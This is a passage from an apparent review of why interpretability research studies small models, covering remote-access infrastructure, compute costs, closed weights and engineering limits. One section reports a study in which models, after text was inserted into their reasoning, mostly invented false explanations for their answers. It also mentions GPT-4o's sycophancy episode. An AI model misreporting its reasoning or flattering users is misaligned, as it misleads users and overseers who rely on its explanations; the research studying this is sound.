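Before running the user's code, NNsight turns it into a graph of operations that specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them and which values to write back. If the user requests remote execution, NNsight sends this graph to NDIF as a text file. A very large model such as Llama 3.1 405B is divided among many GPUs, so the server sends the whole graph to each part of the model. The server carries out the user's operations as the model runs, then returns only the values the user asked to save.

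NDIF patches activations on the server and can return a single number, such as a logit difference, which saves a lot of data transfer. Petals, an earlier service, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but users have to download an activation to patch it, then send it back. In tests on matched hardware, the two services were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

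Several people can use the same loaded model, because one user's changes apply only to that user's run. Users can't alter the stored weights, and they need the model provider's permission to use restricted-access models. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar work, requires a separate copy of the model for each user.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a dedicated machine, using Meta's OPT models from 125M to 66B parameters. Remote patching through NDIF was faster for models of about 3B parameters or more. Sending a request adds a roughly constant delay, which matters less as the model grows, and NDIF users don't have to wait for the model to load. The threshold would change with different hardware or a slower connection.

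Public money pays for much of this. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports NDIF and NNsight under award 2408455. Northeastern University runs the project. Most of the computing runs on DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also credits resources from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free remote access to large models.

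Researchers can use only the models that NDIF hosts, unless they set up their own server with its published code. An early pilot programme covered Llama 3.1 405B, and the belief-tracking study shows that the service can support a real investigation at that size. But three of that study's authors, including David Bau, who leads the Northeastern group, also helped to create NDIF, so the study is weaker evidence of how easily an unconnected group could do the same.

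NDIF gives no access to closed-weight models such as Claude. Its creators argue that companies could offer a similar service while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

### DeepSeek-R1 and other models above 100B

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671B parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues at Emory University and the University of Illinois tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B.

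Researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, then inserted a sentence into each model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. Some of the sentences gave a plausible reason and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Without the inserted sentence, the models named the obvious choice more than 99% of the time. When the sentence gave an extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 named the obvious choice 26% of the time and the Qwen models about 8%.

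When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models rarely mentioned the extreme reason. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5% of cases, Qwen3 235B in 18% and Qwen3 8B in 1%. They usually invented another explanation, and while they did, activation directions related to flattery and deception were strongly active.

These experiments show that the written reasoning affects the answer, but they don't show how. The researchers changed the text rather than a component of the model, and the activity they measured accompanied the false explanations but may not have caused them. Like Anthropic's monitoring of Claude, this work doesn't identify a circuit. Even so, outsiders couldn't run the same tests on the leading closed models, because those models' full reasoning is not public.

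Companies have also studied open models they did not develop. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and, in 2025, for DeepSeek-R1. These autoencoders identify features but not the connections between them.

| Work | Largest model | What it identifies | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | A circuit of attention heads | Mostly academic |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | The steps of an algorithm, by layer and token | Academic |
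| Hao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Directions in the activations | Academic |
| Goodfire's sparse autoencoders | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Features | Commercial |

None of the four traces a circuit from component to component in a model above 100B. The belief-tracking study comes closest, but did its most detailed work on the 70B model. Ready-made tools don't yet cover models of that size either. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for example, comes in 20B and 120B versions, but in May 2026 the list of transcoders for circuit-tracer's offshoot included only the 20B one.

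### How far open models are behind closed ones

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

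The delay has varied without a clear trend. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Both measures could understate the gap, because companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

A circuit found in Kimi K3.1 Pro would not show how Claude Fable 5.1 does the same task. But researchers who want to study a highly capable model, rather than a specific company's product, can now download the weights of one that would have been the best available a few months earlier.

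Few groups could run Kimi K3 themselves. According to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights would fill seventy 80 GB GPUs at 16 bits per parameter, or 35 at 8 bits.

The models in the two circuit-style studies are much older than the leading open ones. Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024 and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 that July. These models were fairly new when the studies appeared in 2025, but by December 2026 they were more than two years old. The best open model at that point was about three months behind the best closed models.

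## How much of the gap is compute and how much is access

Researchers outside the big companies can't trace circuits in closed-weight models, and many have only a few GPUs. Either problem could explain why circuit papers study such small models. The remedies differ, because releasing the weights of closed models would not help someone who can't run the open ones. Closed weights account for only a small part of the gap in parameter count. Compute matters more, mainly because it limits how thoroughly researchers can test a model. In several of the six cases, other causes matter more than either compute or access.

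### Two ratios

The gap between the largest closed model and the model in a particular study is the product of two ratios:

largest closed / studied = (largest closed / largest open) × (largest open / studied)

An outsider with unlimited money still couldn't study a model larger than the largest open one, so the first ratio on the right measures the effect of access. The second ratio covers everything else, including compute, engineering, people's time and the choice of research question.

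Companies now rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, but some did in 2022, when Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. One of the largest closed models then was Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, with 530B parameters. One of the largest open ones was BLOOM, with 176B. GPT-2 small has 0.124B, so the overall gap was about 4,300-fold:

530 / 0.124 = (530 / 176) × (176 / 0.124) ≈ 3 × 1,420

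Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole gap. Measured this way, access accounts for 13% of the gap and everything else for 87%.

Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 930 times as many as the 3B median in the hand count of circuit papers. The size of the largest closed model in 2026 is unknown, but it would have to be about 930 times larger again, or 2,600 trillion parameters, for access to account for half of the gap on a log scale.

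The split looks quite different for the biggest outside studies. When Prakash and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 405B in 2025, the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was available, so their second ratio (671B to 405B) was only about 1.7. If the largest closed models at the time had more than about 1.1 trillion parameters, access accounted for more of the gap than compute did.

The tenfold median gap that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found for 2024 falls entirely within the second ratio. They compared the open models in research papers with the open models that developers had released. Anyone could have downloaded the larger models, so closed weights can't have caused the gap. If companies had also released their closed models, the median released model would probably have been larger, and the gap would have grown unless researchers had switched to those models.

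Parameter counts miss one effect of access. Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model, and outsiders might well have been able to run it, but they couldn't study it because they didn't have the weights.

### When access is the obstacle

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how 66 AI safety papers used models and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 used models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used open models and two used a mixture. None relied only on an API, which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. The search for papers started from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it favoured researchers who had their own models.

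Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly affected which projects they took on. Some had dropped projects because they lacked it. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then keeps using x and y. The best closed models did this easily, but the largest open models of the time struggled. The interviewee doubted it was worth studying the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task.

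Bucknall and Trager concluded that limited access to large models was not yet holding back interpretability research. Most of the research used toy models because the methods were too immature and needed too much computation to be used on the largest models. They thought access would matter more if the methods matured.

Access has become less of an obstacle because open models now trail closed ones by only a few months. The belief-tracking study, for example, used Llama 3 70B to examine a task closely related to variable binding.

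Access still matters when the question is about one company's product. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) discusses an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, OpenAI detected the sycophancy from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the post-training and system prompt, without finding a circuit. An outside group looking for one would have needed GPT-4o's weights or a service that exposed its activations.

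Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies offer a research API. Its core features include output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models, but not reading or changing activations, which circuit work requires. Companies have reasons to withhold that access, since it could reveal trade secrets or help others build dangerous systems. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements.

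### What patching costs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 IOI prompts, using a machine with four H100 GPUs. With NNsight, one patch took 0.073 seconds on GPT-2 XL (1.5B parameters) and 0.335 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has about five times as many parameters and took 4.6 times as long. Other software was about equally fast on the 8B model.

A patch therefore takes little compute, and the total depends on how many patches a study needs. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama 3.2 1B. Each of a head's three inputs has an edge from every earlier component, so doubling the number of heads roughly quadruples the number of edges.

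The table uses the same counting rule for three models and multiplies the counts by the measured times. The 70B model's figures assume that the time per patch rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Model | Heads | Edges | Time to patch every head | Time to patch every edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 2.2 million | 1.5 minutes | 1.9 days |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.6 million | 6 minutes | 6 days |
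| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 40 million | 4 hours | 3.7 years |

These times are for one batch of 32 prompts, and most studies use more prompts. At $3 per H100-hour for each of the four GPUs, patching every head in the 70B model would cost about $50, and patching every edge would cost about $390,000.

ACDC took Bayat Makou and colleagues about ten GPU-hours per circuit, even in models of 1.4B parameters or fewer, because it tests edges one at a time. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate the effect of each edge. Compute therefore rules out an exhaustive search of a 70B model's edges, but not a search of its heads or a gradient-based estimate.

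### What it costs to rent the hardware

Researchers also need hardware to hold the model while they work. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving a machine with eight 80 GB A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, which is $14.84 an hour, or $1.86 per GPU. To convert this into a cost per project, the table uses the average project length of 161 days from a survey of 229 first authors in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

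| Model size | A100s | Rent per hour | Rent for 161 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1 | $1.86 | $7,200 |
| 70B | 2 | $3.71 | $14,300 |
| 1 trillion | 32 | $59 | $229,000 |

The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 25 GPUs, but these machines have eight GPUs each, so the table includes four whole machines. Short rentals cost more per hour than a five-year reservation, but few projects would need the model loaded continuously for five months.

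Renting hardware for a 70B model costs only twice as much as for an 8B model, but renting it for a trillion-parameter model costs sixteen times as much as for a 70B model. Hardware costs could therefore explain why outsiders rarely study the largest open models. They explain much less well why 15 of the 17 papers with known model sizes in the hand count study only models below 10B.

### The GPUs that academics have

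Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud computing. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs. The sample was small, and it wasn't random because the survey recruited people by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack.

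Bigger samples of papers give similar figures. Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and also found a median of four GPUs, though only about one in six papers reported the number. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two, 52% used three to eight and 12% used nine or more. The most common GPU was the A100.

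Academics' hardware has also improved quickly. In Chen and colleagues' data, the median paper's computing capacity rose nearly fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because of newer GPUs. Over the same period, GPT-2 small remained the standard test model for circuit methods.

Computing resources are unequal, however. Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry involvement reported 85% more capacity than others from the same year, conference and topic. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) describes university computing as considerably less well resourced than national and industrial computing. Even shared public machines mainly serve well-funded institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and about three-quarters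 of the computing time.

Still, four GPUs can hold much larger models than most circuit studies use. Four RTX 3090s, popular desktop GPUs with 24 GB of memory each, can hold the weights of a 48B model at 16 bits, and four 80 GB A100s can hold those of a 160B model. The median model in the hand count has 3B parameters, which take up 6 GB. Gradients and stored activations need memory too, but they probably don't account for the sixteenfold difference between 6 GB and the 96 GB on four 3090s.

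In surveys, researchers also tend not to put compute first. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that compute was not their main constraint and that more of them named talent as an important factor. *Resource Democratization* analysed more than 500 responses, possibly from an overlapping group, and found more concern about talent and data than about compute, with few differences between academia and industry.

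Neither survey was specifically about interpretability. Such surveys may also underestimate the effect of compute, because people tend to plan projects around the GPUs they have. Someone with four GPUs who never considered studying a 405B model wouldn't report compute as a constraint.

### Less detail instead of a smaller model

A shortage of compute can also lead researchers to measure less. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why seven models, from 124M to 7B parameters, make mistakes when closing brackets in code. For example, a model should follow "print(str(str(454" with three closing brackets. All seven models were nearly perfect when the code needed one or two closing brackets, but the four GPT-2 models failed every time it needed four.

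The models contained attention heads that favoured the right answer, but less reliable components outweighed them. When Rai and colleagues strengthened the ten most reliable heads in GPT-2 XL, its accuracy rose from 0% to almost 100%.

For comparison, they looked for circuits by activation patching. They patched only the attention heads and kept all the MLPs in the circuit, because searching both would have taken too much computation. By their count, CodeLlama 7B has 1,024 heads and 131,072 MLP neurons. At the speed that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, patching every head on 350 prompts for each of the four versions of the task would take about four hours, and patching every neuron would take about three weeks.

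Rai and colleagues tried several faster approximations, including edge attribution patching, but the resulting circuits weren't reasonably faithful to the models. They therefore used the slower method on fewer components, so their circuits can't show which neurons contribute to the answer.

Wu and Barez had similar trouble with approximations when they looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, EAP-IG's circuits did no better than randomly chosen edges until they included about 100,000 of Llama 3.2 1B's edges, or 26%. Making its gradient estimate finer didn't help.

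They then noticed that a search on a paraphrase sometimes succeeded where a search on the original question had failed, so they generated several candidate circuits for each question and kept the best. On an average MMLU question, a circuit with 1.3% of the edges then recovered about 60% of the model's performance. The extra searches made the low-compute method more useful but reduced its compute advantage.

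Compute limits model size most directly when a study has to train its own models. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to reproduce Pythia models on four A100s, using the fastest settings they could find. Pythia-160M would take three days, Pythia-1B 18 days and Pythia-6.9B 170 days. Xu trained six copies of a 51M model. Training six copies of a 1B model would take 108 days at the Pythia-1B rate, which supports Xu's view that repeating the experiment above 1B would cost too much.

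Compute also limits the size of the matched models needed to settle whether grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. An academic group with four A100s could train them at 160M or 410M parameters, but would struggle at 7B.

### Engineering

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that engineering and infrastructure are part of the problem. They write that labs with 80 GB GPUs can study models of up to about 70B parameters, but that larger models are much harder to study. A 530B model needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, so researchers have to split it across several machines and adapt their experimental code to work with the split model.

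The evidence that engineering explains the gap comes partly from the many papers that kept using weaker models after better open ones had appeared. But the survey didn't record why researchers chose their models, so it can't distinguish engineering from a shortage of time or a preference for familiar models.

Engineering difficulty is a good explanation for why so few studies use models above 70B. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of memory at 16 bits, more than the 640 GB in a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents had no support for running a job across several machines. At 8 bits, the precision Prakash and colleagues used, the 405B model fits on a single eight-GPU machine.

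Engineering difficulty explains less of the gap for models below 70B. A 14B or 27B model fits on a single 80 GB GPU, and Feldhus and colleagues ran both sizes in the same software people use for GPT-2 small. NDIF also handles much of the engineering for the models it hosts, yet no paper in the hand count studied a model above 31B. Researchers may be slow to take up a new service, or many of them may have had no reason to study a bigger model.

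### Human time

Researchers' time limits companies as well as universities. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project had four active contributors and lasted 123 days. A team that size can easily run more patches than it can interpret. In the Chinchilla study, for example, manual work seems to have been a bigger obstacle than compute.

More compute can add to researchers' work, because larger transcoders produce more features to sort. Language models may help with the sorting, but someone still has to judge whether the resulting explanation is right.

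Researchers' time and compute are also partly interchangeable. A group can use GPU-hours to run a full sweep, or have people choose which heads to test. When a study examined only a few components, it is therefore hard to tell whether the group was short of GPUs or people.

### Questions that suit small models

Some researchers would choose a small model even if they had unlimited GPUs and staff. The 2026 test of faithfulness scores, for example, needed models with published circuits.

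Experiments on small models also give faster feedback, which is partly why Nanda leaned further towards them after the Chinchilla study. If mechanisms usually carry over, as the main steps of the IOI algorithm did in Pythia, a researcher with a fixed budget learns more from many experiments on a small model than from a few on a large one.

The main objection to studying small models is that they can't do many of the tasks worth explaining. In an essay, Potts urges the field to analyse problems that matter and not just toy problems. The essay doesn't discuss model size, but following that advice would often rule out GPT-2 small.

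Answering this objection doesn't usually require the largest model. Gemma 2 2B was enough for the abstract-rule task, and Qwen2.5 14B was enough for belief tracking. A sensible default is to use the smallest model that does the task well, then test the main result on a larger one. Researchers who followed this rule would mostly study models far smaller than the largest open ones, so part of the second ratio may reflect good judgement.

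### Comparing the six cases

Limited access and compute are not the only obstacles to studying the largest models in full detail. The companies' own studies are the best test of this, because their researchers had the weights and far more hardware than a university group. Even so, Anthropic did much of its method development on an 18-layer model, Google DeepMind tested a faster form of patching on Pythia, and OpenAI built small sparse models for circuit research.

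| Case | Who had the weights | Main limits on size or detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Anyone | Need for a known circuit |
| Pythia | Anyone | Compute for repeated searches; need for matched models |
| Chinchilla | Google DeepMind | Software and months of manual work |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Gaps in the method; human time |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone | Ready-made tools and benchmarks; compute for finer detail |
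| Llama models of 70B and 405B | Anyone | Engineering; compute for finer detail |

Closed weights kept outsiders from studying circuits in Chinchilla and Haiku, but didn't determine the choice of model in the other four rows. In three of the six rows, researchers could run the model they had chosen, but limited compute restricted how many searches they ran or how closely they examined it.

The evidence isn't enough to assign a percentage to each cause within the second ratio. Compute and engineering needs rise together, because a model that needs more GPUs also needs more complicated software. Tools and habit are just as hard to separate. For example, people build tools for Gemma 2 2B because many researchers already use it, and those tools attract more researchers.

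Access and the choice of question also affect each other. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees dropped projects they couldn't carry out, so those projects produced no papers to count. A survey that asked authors which model they would have used with free hardware, technical help and full access would provide better evidence than model sizes alone. It would be even better to give some groups hosted access and engineering support and see whether they moved to larger models or ran more detailed experiments on the same ones.
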